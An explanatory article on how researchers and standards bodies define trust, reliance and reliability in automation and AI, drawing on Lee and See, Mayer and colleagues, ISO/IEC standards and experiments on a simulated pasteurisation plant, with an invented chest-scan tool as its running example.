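# Defining trust in AI systems: confidence in reliability and goal attainment, and the disputes over that definition

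## What trust, reliance and reliability mean

Researchers in several fields study trust in AI systems, but they disagree about what it is. Those in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. In practice, they often reduce this to confidence that the machine works reliably. Philosophers mostly start from trust between people, and many hold that such confidence, however well founded, does not amount to trust. Everyday English uses "trust", "rely on" and "reliable" almost interchangeably, so the dispute is hard to follow without first distinguishing them.

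An invented example helps to distinguish trust, reliance and reliability. A hospital buys a tool that reads chest scans and marks each one as clear or suspect. In tests on the hospital's own patients, the tool is right in 95 of 100 cases. A doctor sees the result beside the scan and decides what to do for the patient.

### Four things to keep apart

The figure of 95 in 100 describes the tool's *reliability*, which is how dependably it performs a stated function under stated conditions, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. The function here is sorting chest scans into clear and suspect, so the figure doesn't measure whether the tool can tell pneumonia from a tumour. The conditions are this hospital's scanner and patients. If the hospital replaces the scanner, the figure is out of date until somebody repeats the test.

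*Trustworthiness* is whatever makes trust in the tool deserved, whether or not anyone trusts it. Reliability is part of this, and some writers come close to treating a machine's capability as the whole of it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely cited review, plots people's trust against a machine's capability and puts "trustworthiness" in brackets on the capability axis. But suppose the maker of the scan tool copies every image to an insurance company without telling the hospital. The tool is still right in 95 of 100 cases, yet many patients would presumably feel that it no longer deserves their trust. One could reply that only the maker is untrustworthy, not the tool, and people who agree on every fact about the tool can still disagree about that.

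*Trust* is the doctor's attitude to the tool, and it can be higher or lower than the tool deserves. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical literature, give a human example of each. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification, and a court eventually found her guilty of fraud. Her patients very likely trusted her as a competent professional because they didn't know she was unqualified. People also withhold trust from someone who deserves it because of a bias about that person's race, gender or social class. Doctors can make both mistakes with the scan tool. One might trust it because the sales demonstration went well, and another might dismiss it because an earlier product from another company was poor, without either having learned how often this tool is right.

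The doctor *relies* on the tool when she acts on the supposition that its result is correct. Lee and See report that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't, but that trust does not completely determine reliance. For example, a doctor on a night shift may think the tool is poor but still rely on it all night, because she has three hundred scans in the queue, no second reader, and a hospital rule that she must first open the scans the tool marks as suspect and leave the clear ones for the morning. Another doctor, in a quiet clinic, may think the tool is excellent but never use it because she can read a scan in less time than it takes to log in.

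The research that Lee and See review describes cases similar to the clinic doctor's. Some operators trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in their own skill also affect what operators do, whatever they think of the machine. Lee and See therefore warn against defining trust as a behaviour, because researchers who do so will mistake the effects of these other factors for effects of trust. For example, a researcher who measured trust by how often doctors follow the tool's results would count the night-shift doctor among its most trusting users.

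Reliance also comes in degrees. The night-shift doctor lets the tool order her queue. Another doctor might let it settle only the borderline scans, and a third might sign off every clear scan without opening the image. Lee and See treat reliance as switching a machine on or off to simplify the discussion, but they acknowledge that real reliance is often more graded.

Researchers use "reliance" in different senses. Durán and Pozzi use it for an expectation that the trustee (the person or system that someone trusts) will go on performing as expected, which makes reliance a state of mind and a part of trust. Lee and See use it for behaviour. Only the behavioural sense fits the night-shift doctor, who relies on the tool without having that expectation.

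### Misuse and disuse

Engineers wanted a definition of trust because people kept using capable machines badly. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished three such failures. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which can lead an operator to monitor the machine poorly or can bias her decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the people left to work alongside the machine, and they argued that it can promote both misuse and disuse. Lee and See connected these failures to attitudes. Trusting a machine beyond its capabilities may lead to misuse, while trusting it less than its capabilities warrant may lead to disuse.

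One of their examples of misuse is the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. On 10 June 1995, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, the ship ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers believed they were about 17 miles from there. Nobody died or was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). It found that the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver worked loose about 52 minutes after departure. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading and speed. The manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to detect the switch, so it kept steering by the estimated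 position and no longer corrected for wind, current or sea, which slowly pushed the ship off its track.

The receiver's warnings were weak. It chirped for one second and then displayed two small abbreviations on its screen, which was in the chart room behind the officers' console. The officers counted on a different alarm, which sounded when the GPS position and the autopilot's dead reckoning disagreed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations drew on the same compass and speed data, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. The second officer did not use it to check the GPS because he regarded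 it as a backup in case the GPS failed.

On the last evening, the chief officer picked up a buoy on radar and took it for the one at the entrance to the shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy on the route, but he told the master he had because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He took no action when lookouts reported red lights and, later, blue and white water dead ahead. According to the NTSB, the crew failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours, while Lee and See give 24.

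The navigation system had been reliable. The NTSB concluded that after three and a half years of good performance, the officers may have believed they no longer needed the traditional practice of comparing two independent sources of position. That performance had depended on a connected antenna. The officers' trust was sensible while the antenna was connected, but they kept trusting the system after it disconnected.

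It is unclear how far trust caused the accident, because a bored or badly trained officer can behave exactly as an overtrusting one does. The NTSB itself hedged with "may have believed". In its statement of probable cause, it listed overreliance alongside the cruise line's failure to train its officers adequately, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and its operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course.

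The evidence for disuse is thinner. Lee and See give one sentence to their example, which comes from field research that Shoshana Zuboff published in 1988. Some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits the controllers could have brought. Elsewhere in the review, Lee and See summarise Zuboff as finding that operators who had already been around computer systems were readier to trust and accept them, and that trust in new technology rested at first on trial and error, then on an understanding of how the technology operated, and finally on faith. This is consistent with the idea that the operators who refused the controllers lacked trust in them, but the refusal alone doesn't establish it, because an operator can refuse a controller he considers perfectly capable if he expects to lose his job to it.

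According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is. For example, if 20 of every 1,000 patients have the disease and the scan tool is right for 95% of both sick and healthy patients, it marks 19 of the 20 sick patients as suspect, along with 49 of the 980 healthy ones. A doctor who follows up all 68 suspect scans finds that nearly three-quarters are false alarms, and she may well start to ignore the tool's warnings. Yet the tool is as reliable as the hospital's tests indicated, and only one of the 932 patients it clears is sick. If the false alarms lead her to stop using it altogether, she loses a good way of ruling the disease out.

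### Prediction of use and the morality of dependence

Because of both kinds of failure, human factors researchers needed to predict when people would use a machine and when they would not. Parasuraman and Riley thought this difficult because trust, mental workload and risk all influence use and interact with each other, and because individuals differ a great deal. For this practical purpose, a good definition of trust identifies a state of the operator that researchers can measure and that makes reliance more or less likely. Researchers can use such a definition without settling whether a machine is the sort of thing anyone ought to trust.

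Philosophers began studying trust as part of the morality of depending on other people. Durán and Pozzi give the example of a physician whose patient expects her to make accurate diagnoses because she has been to medical school. He also expects her to act in his best interest, which is a moral demand that her medical knowledge alone does not meet. On this view, trust is reliance, by which they mean an expectation, plus an "extra factor" that different philosophers identify with goodwill, commitment or responsibility. The extra factor is meant to explain why a friend can betray someone while a light bulb can only stop working.

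In the hospital, these starting points lead to different questions. A human factors researcher would ask how often the doctor overrules the scan tool, and whether she does so in the right cases. A philosopher might ask whether someone has let down the patient whose tumour the tool missed, or whether a device has merely failed, as anyone could have expected it to in five cases out of 100.

The two inquiries meet over AI systems because hospitals, courts and banks are using such systems for decisions in which people used to depend on one another, and because public bodies now ask for "trustworthy" AI, as the European Commission did in its 2019 guidelines. It therefore matters whether trust in an AI system is only confidence that it works and serves one's goals, or requires something more. If confidence is enough, a hospital that wants its doctors to trust the scan tool should improve the tool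 and show them the test results. If trust requires something more, better test results will not supply it, and the hospital may have to look for it in the people who built and bought the tool, or stop calling the doctors' attitude trust.

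## The standard definition in human factors, clause by clause

By 2004, researchers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness, a state of risk and a trait of character. Lee and See proposed a definition meant to apply to both people and machines. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals in a ...". This is the *goal-attainment definition*, so called because it ties trust to what the trustor (the person who trusts) is trying to achieve. It has five parts, and removing each in turn shows what that part excludes.

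### What each clause rules out

Lee and See use *attitude* to mean an evaluation that involves feeling. This separates trust from action, so the night-shift doctor who thinks a tool is poor but lets it order her queue does not trust it. It also separates trust from character traits. The psychologist Julian Rotter had defined trust as an enduring part of personality, which implies that a trusting person would trust the scan tool before hearing of it. Such traits can also be a poor guide to how people deal with a particular machine. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to find people inclined to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, those people detected 53.4% of its failures, while people who scored low on the questionnaire detected 18.7%.

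The word "attitude" less clearly excludes a plain belief. An attitude "that an agent will help" sounds like an expectation, and several of the older definitions that Lee and See collected use the word "expectation". Lee and See nevertheless hold that trust is ultimately an emotional response. A nervous flyer may grip the armrest all the way even though she knows the accident statistics and fully expects to land safely. If trust were only a belief, she would trust the aircraft completely.

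In support, Lee and See cite gambling experiments with healthy participants. Before they recognised which choices were risky, these participants began to avoid them and showed a measurable skin response when about to make one. Patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes, who reasoned normally but lacked these emotional signals, did much worse. The experiments did not involve supervising machines, and Lee and See say only that emotion "may be" critical to the decision to rely on automation.

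The word *agent* excludes things like the weather. A farmer who feels sure that rain will save his crop has a goal, cannot be certain of reaching it, and could lose a year's income. Without this clause, the definition would count him as trusting the rain in the same sense as he trusts his vet. Lee and See define an agent as a person or a piece of automation that "actively interacts with the environment" on someone's behalf, and automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. A climber's rope does none of these things, but the scan tool qualifies because it transforms an image into a verdict.

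Using one word for people and machines assumes that trust in them is similar enough for one definition. The evidence for this is mixed. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed an automatic controller would take over and others believed another operator would, but the same controller ran the pump in both conditions. Trust was more strongly related to the decision to hand over when participants thought they were dealing with a machine. When they thought they were dealing with a person, those who believed others saw them as untrustworthy were also more likely to delegate. One suggested explanation is that operators feel solely responsible when they work with a machine but share responsibility when they work with a person. The experiment concerned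 what leads people to delegate, so it does not rule out a single definition, but it is a reason not to assume that findings about trust between people also apply to trust in machines.

*The individual's goals* distinguish trust from prediction. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, describe a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Because he is entirely predictable, his staff will not risk telling him anything. Similarly, a smuggler at an airport may be as sure as the customs officer that the scanner will find what is in his bag. Under Lee and See's definition, only the officer trusts the scanner, because finding the contraband serves his goals and not the smuggler's. The definition covers the goals of the person who trusts, not those of the machine's maker or owner.

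The requirement of *uncertainty* excludes cases in which the outcome is already known. Suppose a lecturer demonstrates the scan tool to students using twenty scans she ran the day before, knowing that the tool always gives the same result for the same image. She expects the tool to help her and would be embarrassed if it didn't, but she hardly needs to trust it. Lee and See observe that trust matters less in stable organisations with fixed procedures, and more where automation is too complex for its users to understand completely. Taken literally, the clause oddly implies that someone who knew a system was perfectly dependable would have no occasion to trust it. Greater reliability would increase trust up to a point and then make it unnecessary.

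Without *vulnerability*, the definition would cover idle curiosity. A retired radiologist might try the tool at home on a public collection of scans, to see whether it can help him beat his old quiz score. He has a goal and doesn't know how the tool will do, but nothing depends on the result. Mayer and colleagues say that being vulnerable implies having "something of importance to be lost".

This clause is hard to satisfy in experiments. Most of the studies Lee and See reviewed used microworlds, simplified versions of real systems that are easier to control. A participant who ruins a simulated batch of milk loses little unless her pay depends on the result. But people may care about doing well even in a game, and Lee and See also cite field studies of aircraft, ships and process plants in which trust affected how people worked.

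### From belief to behaviour

Lee and See took their account of how trust leads to use from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, who distinguished four steps: belief, attitude, intention and behaviour. A doctor learns that the scan tool is right in 95 of 100 cases, and she sees it catch a tumour she had missed. These experiences give her *beliefs* about the tool, from which she forms an *attitude*, a favourable feeling about what it will do for her. The attitude inclines her towards an *intention*, say to open the suspect scans first. Whether the intention leads to *behaviour* depends on circumstances, such as whether the tool is running and whether she has time to log in.

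Trust is at the second step and reliance at the fourth. Workload, self-confidence and other influences come in between, so Lee and See warn against defining trust as a behaviour, and they do not define it as an intention either. An experienced specialist and a trainee might trust the tool equally, but the specialist leaves it off because she trusts her own eyes more, while the trainee uses it for every scan because he trusts his own eyes less. Lee and See also report a study in which drivers with low trust in automated hazard signs and low self-confidence had nothing they were comfortable depending on, and their workload rose.

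Time pressure makes it especially hard to infer trust from behaviour, because it can either increase or decrease use. An operator in a hurry may have no time to switch a machine on, while the night-shift doctor has no time to work without one. Researchers therefore cannot correct for time pressure by assuming that it always makes people use automation more, or always less, than their trust alone would lead them to.

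Lee and See's full model adds feedback loops to the four steps. Trust affects which information people look for and how they interpret it, and relying on a machine gives them new experience of it. A doctor who decides in her first week that the tool is useless may stop opening it and so never see the cases that could change her mind.

### Willingness and behaviour as alternatives

The definition by Mayer and colleagues, which Lee and See described as the most widely used, puts trust one step later, as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness must come from an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trustor, and it must hold "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Mayer and colleagues say that trust is the willingness to take a risk, not the act of taking it. Other researchers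 have gone further and defined trust as the state of risk that results from such actions.

A hypothetical case shows how the three differ. In March, a doctor reads the test results for the scan tool, watches it work and comes to think that it will help her, but she still opens every scan herself. In June, a colleague retires and her queue doubles. She is now willing to accept the tool's clear results without looking at the images, but the hospital's software won't let anyone sign off an unopened scan. An update in September removes the restriction, and that afternoon she signs off forty unopened scans, though her opinion of the tool has not changed since March.

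She has trusted the tool since March on Lee and See's definition, since June on Mayer and colleagues' definition, and since September on a behavioural definition. Lee and See can object that her view of the tool did not change in June or September. Her workload changed, and then a piece of software did, and a researcher who dated her trust from either event would have mistaken its cause.

Mayer and colleagues have a good reply for the period before June. A doctor who opens every scan has risked nothing on the tool and is not prepared to, so it seems natural to say she thinks well of it but does not yet trust it. The behavioural definition has a practical advantage, since only the September change appears in the hospital's records. However, judging by behaviour can mistake distrust for trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who works with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful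 manager would punish that colleague for harming him.

Mayer and colleagues' definition differs in two other ways that matter for AI. They wrote it about people, and they restrict it to trustees whom the trustor perceives as acting "with volition". It would therefore apply to the scan tool only if the doctor saw the tool as having something like a will. Researchers have nevertheless applied the definition to AI systems, usually without mentioning this restriction.

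Mayer and colleagues also require the trustor to recognise the risk, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between confidence and trust. Someone who leaves the house unarmed every morning without considering the alternative has confidence, while someone who considers the alternatives and accepts that others may disappoint him has trust. By this test, if the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had stopped considering that their GPS position might be wrong, they had confidence rather than trust, even though the case is a standard example of overtrust. Lee and See's wording avoids this result because it requires only that the situation be uncertain, whether or not anyone notices. This is an advantage for studying accidents, because an operator who no longer sees any risk is the one most likely to miss a failure.

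### How trust became confidence that a system behaves as intended

Engineers who write standards have used a shorter definition. In 2011 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a joint standard on software quality, ISO/IEC 25010, which treated trust as one part of user satisfaction, alongside usefulness, pleasure and comfort. It defined trust as the "confidence that a product or system will behave as intended" held by users and others with a stake in the product. In 2020 the two bodies' subcommittee on AI adopted this definition for TR 24028, a technical report on trustworthiness. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working list of the subcommittee's terms, gives the wording and its origin.

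The same technical report defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". Together, the two entries give the *narrow reliability definition*, in which trusting a system means little more than being confident that it will perform its function dependably.

Much of the goal-attainment definition is missing here. Uncertainty and vulnerability are no longer required, so the retired radiologist with his quiz can now count as trusting the scan tool. The trustor's goals are also missing. "As intended" refers to someone's intention, and TR 24028 explains the related term "intended use" mainly by the information that comes with the product, which suggests that the intention is the maker's. The smuggler would therefore count as trusting the airport scanner, because he is confident that it will behave as intended.

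The subcommittee gave the software quality standard as its source for the shorter wording, and there is no sign that anyone produced it by cutting clauses from Lee and See's definition. A standards body also has reasons to prefer the shorter wording. Before the first sale, a manufacturer can state how a product should behave and test it, but cannot yet know what each buyer will want from it or how much each could lose. A buyer can write the stated behaviour into a contract. Under a definition that mentions goals and vulnerability, the same product would be more or less trusted depending on who bought it. In human factors, the clauses are meant to capture that difference, but an inspector would find them hard to apply.

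Around 2022 the subcommittee's list marked its definition of trust as a deprecated early working version and gave no newer one. In 2026 a standards shop still sold the technical report containing that definition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2020), and listed it as current. In the software quality family, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), numbered 25019, replaced the part of 25010 that had contained trust. According to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25019*, a summary from a software architecture project, the new standard instead has an entry for "trustworthiness", meaning how confident people are that a system meets their expectations "in a verifiable way".

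The 2023 wording is closer to the user because the standard is now her own expectations rather than someone else's intention. But expectations can differ from goals. A patient who expects to wait four hours, and does, has had his expectation met even if he wanted to be seen sooner.

The word is also confusing, because this "trustworthiness" is a state of the user's mind. ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary that the subcommittee published in 2022, defines trustworthiness as a property of the system, the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee, reports that an advisory group reached a nearly identical definition by collecting contributions and distilling what they had in common. So two ISO/IEC standards published little more than a year apart use the same word for a user's confidence and for the property that should justify it.

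Where a standard or policy document treats trustworthiness as a property, reliability is normally one item among several:

- ISO/IEC 22989 gives twelve examples of its characteristics, including reliability, security, privacy, transparency and usability, and notes that different ones matter in different sectors.
- ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a general vocabulary numbered TS 5723, gives fifteen, adding accuracy, controllability and robustness.
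- The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, has seven characteristics. "Valid and reliable" is one of them, and NIST treats it as the base on which the others rest.
- The European Commission's expert group set out seven requirements in its 2019 guidelines. Reliability falls under technical robustness and safety, while human oversight, privacy, fairness and accountability come under other requirements.

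The contrast is sharpest in TR 24028, which gives the same twelve examples of trustworthiness as ISO/IEC 22989 but defines trust as confidence in intended behaviour. A hospital could trust the scan tool in this sense, because it is confident that the tool will do what its maker intended, without having considered privacy or accountability.

### Seven conceptions in AI ethics research

Researchers on AI ethics disagree even more widely than the standards do. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed papers from two conferences: AIES, on AI, ethics and society, and FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency. They searched the proceedings from 2018 to 2025 for the word "trustworthiness", screened 235 papers and kept 43 that dealt with it in substance. They sorted the ways in which these papers define or conceive of trustworthiness into seven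 themes:

- transparency, for example through good explanations or open statements of uncertainty;
- benchmarks, audits and compliance with rules;
- perceived human likeness, including the relationships people feel they have with a system;
- ethical considerations, among them fairness and respect for what the user intends;
- wider effects on society, with regulation and accountability for harm;
- justified reliance on a system's reliability and technical robustness;
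- existing models, chiefly those of Mayer and colleagues and of Lee and See, and the definitions of NIST and ISO.

Only three of the 43 papers appear under reliability and robustness. When the reviewers checked the papers against the characteristics in ISO/IEC's general vocabulary, they found transparency in 21, accountability and explainability in 12 each, and reliability in three. The narrow reliability definition is not the usual view at these conferences. This partly reflects where the reviewers looked, since one of the conferences has "accountability" and "transparency" in its name. A review of engineering journals might well find the opposite.

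The figures also fit poorly with the review's complaint that current research concentrates on technical attributes, such as reliability, robustness and fairness, and neglects the social setting. Robustness appears in only four papers and reliability in only three. The complaint may be truer of computer science as a whole, to which Mehrotra and colleagues also apply it.

Some papers appear under more than one of the seven themes, and the last theme groups papers by the model they borrowed rather than by how they define trustworthiness, so the themes are not seven rival definitions. But Mehrotra and colleagues identify one real conflict among them. Under the transparency theme, a system deserves trust because people can understand how it reaches its results, while under the reliability theme it deserves trust because it has a record of getting them right, even if nobody can follow its workings.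 The scan tool could easily meet the reliability standard and fail the transparency one.

### "Works as specified" and "helps me reach my goals"

The goal-attainment definition and the narrow reliability definition often give the same answer, and Lee and See's wording helps to explain why. They write that an operator tends to trust automation that "reliably achieves his or her goals", as if dependable operation and the operator's success were the same thing. They nearly are in a control room, where the employer buys a machine to keep the boiler at the right pressure and pays the operator to do the same.

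In other cases, a tool can meet its specification without helping its user reach her goal. The scan tool's specification is to sort chest scans into clear and suspect and to be right in at least 95 of 100 cases. One night it correctly marks two scans as suspect. One shows a slow-growing tumour and the other a collapsed lung that needs attention within the hour. The doctor's goal is to decide whom to see first, and the tool has not helped her do that, although it has worked as specified. Conversely, if the maker had promised 97 correct results in 100 and the tool achieved 95, it would fail its specification but might still get the doctor through her queue in half the time.

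Engineers capture part of this difference with the terms *verification* and *validation*. Verification confirms that a system meets its specified requirements or, in the words of TR 24028, that "the system was built right". Validation confirms that it meets the requirements for a particular intended use, so that "the right system was built". Validation comes closer to the doctor's question. If the hospital had listed "rank suspect scans by urgency" among its requirements, validation would have exposed the problem. But written requirements describe a use that many people share, so they cannot include everything a particular doctor is trying to do on a particular night.

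The people around a system also don't all want the same thing from it. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a draft vocabulary for the software quality standards, includes a note that stakeholders can have interests that oppose each other or the system. The hospital may want shorter queues while the doctor wants fewer missed tumours, and a given sensitivity setting may suit only one of them. A test on the hospital's patients can show that the tool works as specified, but showing that it helps the doctor also requires finding out what she is trying to achieve and whether she would do as well without it.

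## Competence, predictability and benevolence as grounds of trust

The goal-attainment definition describes an attitude without specifying the reasons for it. A doctor may expect the scan tool to help her because she has rarely seen it make a mistake. Her colleague may expect the same because he knows the people who built it and thinks well of them. A run of wrong results would undermine her reason for trusting the tool but would not, at first, undermine his. Researchers call such reasons the grounds or bases of trust. Lee and See tabulated fourteen lists of them, the oldest from 1953, and nearly all concern trust between people.

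### Lists made for people

In 1983 the sociologist Bernard Barber described trust as a set of expectations in social life. The most general is *persistence*, the expectation that the physical, biological and moral order will continue. People also expect *competence*, or technical skill, from someone performing a role, as a patient expects a surgeon to operate well. They expect *fiduciary responsibility* from anyone with a duty to put another person's interests before their own, such as a guardian who looks after a child's inheritance. A skilled surgeon who recommends needless operations is competent but violates this responsibility.

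Two years later the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna described three stages in the growth of trust in close relationships. As Jieun Lee (2020) summarises them in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, trust begins with *predictability*, when one partner has behaved consistently enough for the other to anticipate what he will do next. It moves on to *dependability* when the other trusts him as a person and not just his particular acts. It ends in *faith*, a feeling of security that goes beyond the evidence. For example, a woman whose husband always phones when he is late can predict the call. If she concludes that he is considerate, she finds him dependable. If she feels sure that he would look after her through an illness, though they have never faced one, she has faith in him.

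In a 1995 paper on trust in organisations, Mayer and colleagues reviewed existing lists of grounds for trust and reduced them to three. *Ability* is the skills a trustee needs to get something done in a particular domain. *Integrity* is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. *Benevolence* is good intention towards the trustor, which Lee and See paraphrase as the extent to which the trustee's motives are aligned with the trustor's. Someone can have integrity without special goodwill towards the trustor, like a strict examiner who applies the published rules to every candidate, or benevolence without much integrity, like an uncle who bends the rules for his nephew.

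### Carrying the lists over to machines

Bonnie Muir, a human factors researcher, applied the older lists to machines in papers published in 1987 and 1994. She drew a table with Barber's expectations as rows and Rempel and colleagues' stages as columns, and wrote in each cell what a person might expect of another person or a machine. The entry for competence and predictability is that its behaviour is predictable, and the entry for responsibility and dependability is that it "has a responsible nature". One row includes the expectation that computers are good and decent by nature.

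Muir redefined the columns to make them usable. Predictability became the perceived consistency of a machine's actions in a given situation. Dependability became the extent to which an operator can count on the machine as a whole, rather than on one of its components. Faith became the expectation that the machine will perform in future situations that its record doesn't cover. This last definition leaves out the partner's caring, which was central to faith in Rempel and colleagues' account. A driver who has only braked on dry roads but expects her brakes to work on ice has faith in them in Muir's sense, even though she doesn't suppose that they care about her.

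Lee and See adopted a shorter list that John Lee and Neville Moray proposed for automation in 1992. *Performance* is what the automation does, including its past record. *Process* is how it works, particularly whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. *Purpose* is why it exists, which Lee and See define as the degree to which people use it "within the realm of the designers' intent". The table below follows Lee and See's sorting of the other lists under these headings. They left Muir out, so her row combines the lists she borrowed.

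| List | Setting | Performance | Process | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barber, 1983 | Social life | Competence | Persistence | Fiduciary responsibility |
| Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, 1985 | Close relationships | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
| Zuboff, 1988 | Workers facing new technology | Trial and error | Understanding | Faith |
| Muir, 1994 | Machines | Competence, predictability | Persistence, dependability | Responsibility, faith |
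| Mayer and colleagues, 1995 | Organisations | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |

The scan tool shows how judgements of performance, process and purpose can differ. Its performance is good, with 95 correct results in 100. But suppose the hospital uses a portable scanner for patients too ill to leave their beds, and the tool has learned to mark almost any portable scan as suspect. That shortcut could help its score, because these patients often do have something wrong with them. A doctor who discovered it would have good reason to trust the tool less on grounds of process, particularly if the hospital was about to use portable scanners in its outpatient clinic. On grounds of purpose, she has less reason to trust the tool with children if the company built it to screen healthy adults. If the company also sells follow-up scans, she may wonder whether it designed the tool to mark too many scans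 as suspect.

People usually have direct evidence on one ground and infer the others. Lee and See point out that a good record suggests a sound method, and that knowing the designers' intent suggests the likely method. They report that trust tends to be stable when it rests on several grounds but can collapse quickly when it rests on one. The doctor who knew only the tool's score could therefore quickly lose trust in it when she found out about the portable scans.

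### Where the mapping is forced

Placing Barber's persistence under process is hard to defend. Persistence is an expectation about the world, for instance that the laws of nature will hold tomorrow, and has little to do with how a particular trustee works. It seems to be under process mainly because Barber had three items and the table had three columns.

Faith and benevolence are an odd pair for a different reason. Benevolence is a quality of the trustee, whereas faith means that the trustor believes more than the evidence supports. A passenger who boards a new type of aircraft on its first commercial flight has faith in a machine's competence. Someone can also have excellent evidence of another person's benevolence and so need no faith in it.

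Predictability has no settled place among the grounds of trust. Lee and See list it under performance, next to ability, and describe Rempel and colleagues' predictability as similar to ability. But when they sort a list that Jennings published in 1967, they put predictability under process. They also put consistency from one study under process and reliability from another under performance. These differences matter because competence and predictability don't always go together.

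Suppose two scan tools each read 1,000 scans. The Northern tool gets 100 wrong, all among the 150 scans that came from the portable scanner. The Southern tool gets 50 wrong, with no discernible pattern. The Southern tool is more competent, but a doctor who knows the Northern tool's weakness can read the 150 portable scans herself and, if she reads them correctly, remove every error. If she instead reads 150 of the Southern tool's scans chosen at random, she will catch seven or eight mistakes on average and leave more than 40. To catch them all, she would have to read all 1,000. The Northern tool's advantage depends on her knowing the pattern, and until someone notices it, the tool leaves twice as many errors as the Southern one.

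Operators seem to respond to predictability separately from ability. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. When a fault persisted, trust fell until operators understood it and learned to work around it. Lee and See's list puts predictability and ability under one heading, which hides a difference they found to matter.

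### The pasteurisation plant

In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) tested Muir's scheme in two experiments with a simulated milk plant. A pump moved raw milk from a vat through a heater. Milk that was too cool recirculated and overheated milk went to waste, so operators had to balance flow against temperature to pasteurise as much milk as possible. They could set the pump rate by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

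The experimenters varied the pump's control and its display independently. The pump could deliver exactly the flow that the operator or controller requested, err by a constant amount, or err at random. The display could likewise show the flow correctly, with a constant error, or with a random error. This gave nine versions of the plant. Operators rated how much they trusted the pump and also rated it on the grounds in Muir's scheme, so the experimenters could see which of these ratings best predicted overall trust.

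Operators' trust in the pump depended most on its perceived competence. Trust fell at any sign of incompetence, even when the fault did not affect how much milk the plant produced. Distrust of one function of the pump spread to its other function but not to independent parts of the plant. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. According to Jieun Lee's account of the experiment, trust grew with experience when the pump worked exactly or erred by a constant amount, but not when it erred at random. One would expect this pattern if predictability affects trust separately from competence.

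Muir predicted that trust in a machine would develop as it does between partners, from predictability to dependability to faith. The results showed the opposite order, with faith the best predictor of overall trust early on, followed by dependability and then predictability.

Lee and See reply that performance, process and purpose are levels of attribution, not stages that trust has to pass through in order. People base their trust on whatever information they have. A couple who have just met know little of each other's motives and have to start from behaviour, but an operator may read a description of what a machine is for before she sees it do anything. Muir and Moray's operators had such a description. Lee and See cite another study in which people rated a television's programmes as better when they believed the set was a specialist one, in effect trusting a statement of purpose. A doctor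 who has read the scan tool's brochure but not yet opened a scan would presumably do the same.

This is a sensible reply, but it fits almost any order of results unless researchers control what information people receive. They could test it by giving operators no description of the machine's purpose, in which case faith should lose its early lead.

Jieun Lee's repeat of the experiment also casts some doubt on the early lead. She rebuilt the plant and tested twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba, more participants than in the original. She gave them a detailed manual at the start and trained each for at least eight sessions. Dependability predicted overall trust best at every point she examined. The table shows how much of the variation in overall trust each rating explained on its own.

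| Point in the experiment | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | 42% | 90% | 45% |
| After the first training session | 83% | 92% | 69% |
| After the last training session | 42% | 86% | 26% |
| After the fault-free plant | 69% | 90% | 52% |

The written introduction did not make faith the first basis of trust here, which suggests that such an introduction is not enough, though a manual can explain how a plant works as well as what it is for. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) also found no support for Muir and Moray's order, but it was not a fully independent check because Jieun Lee worked on both studies.

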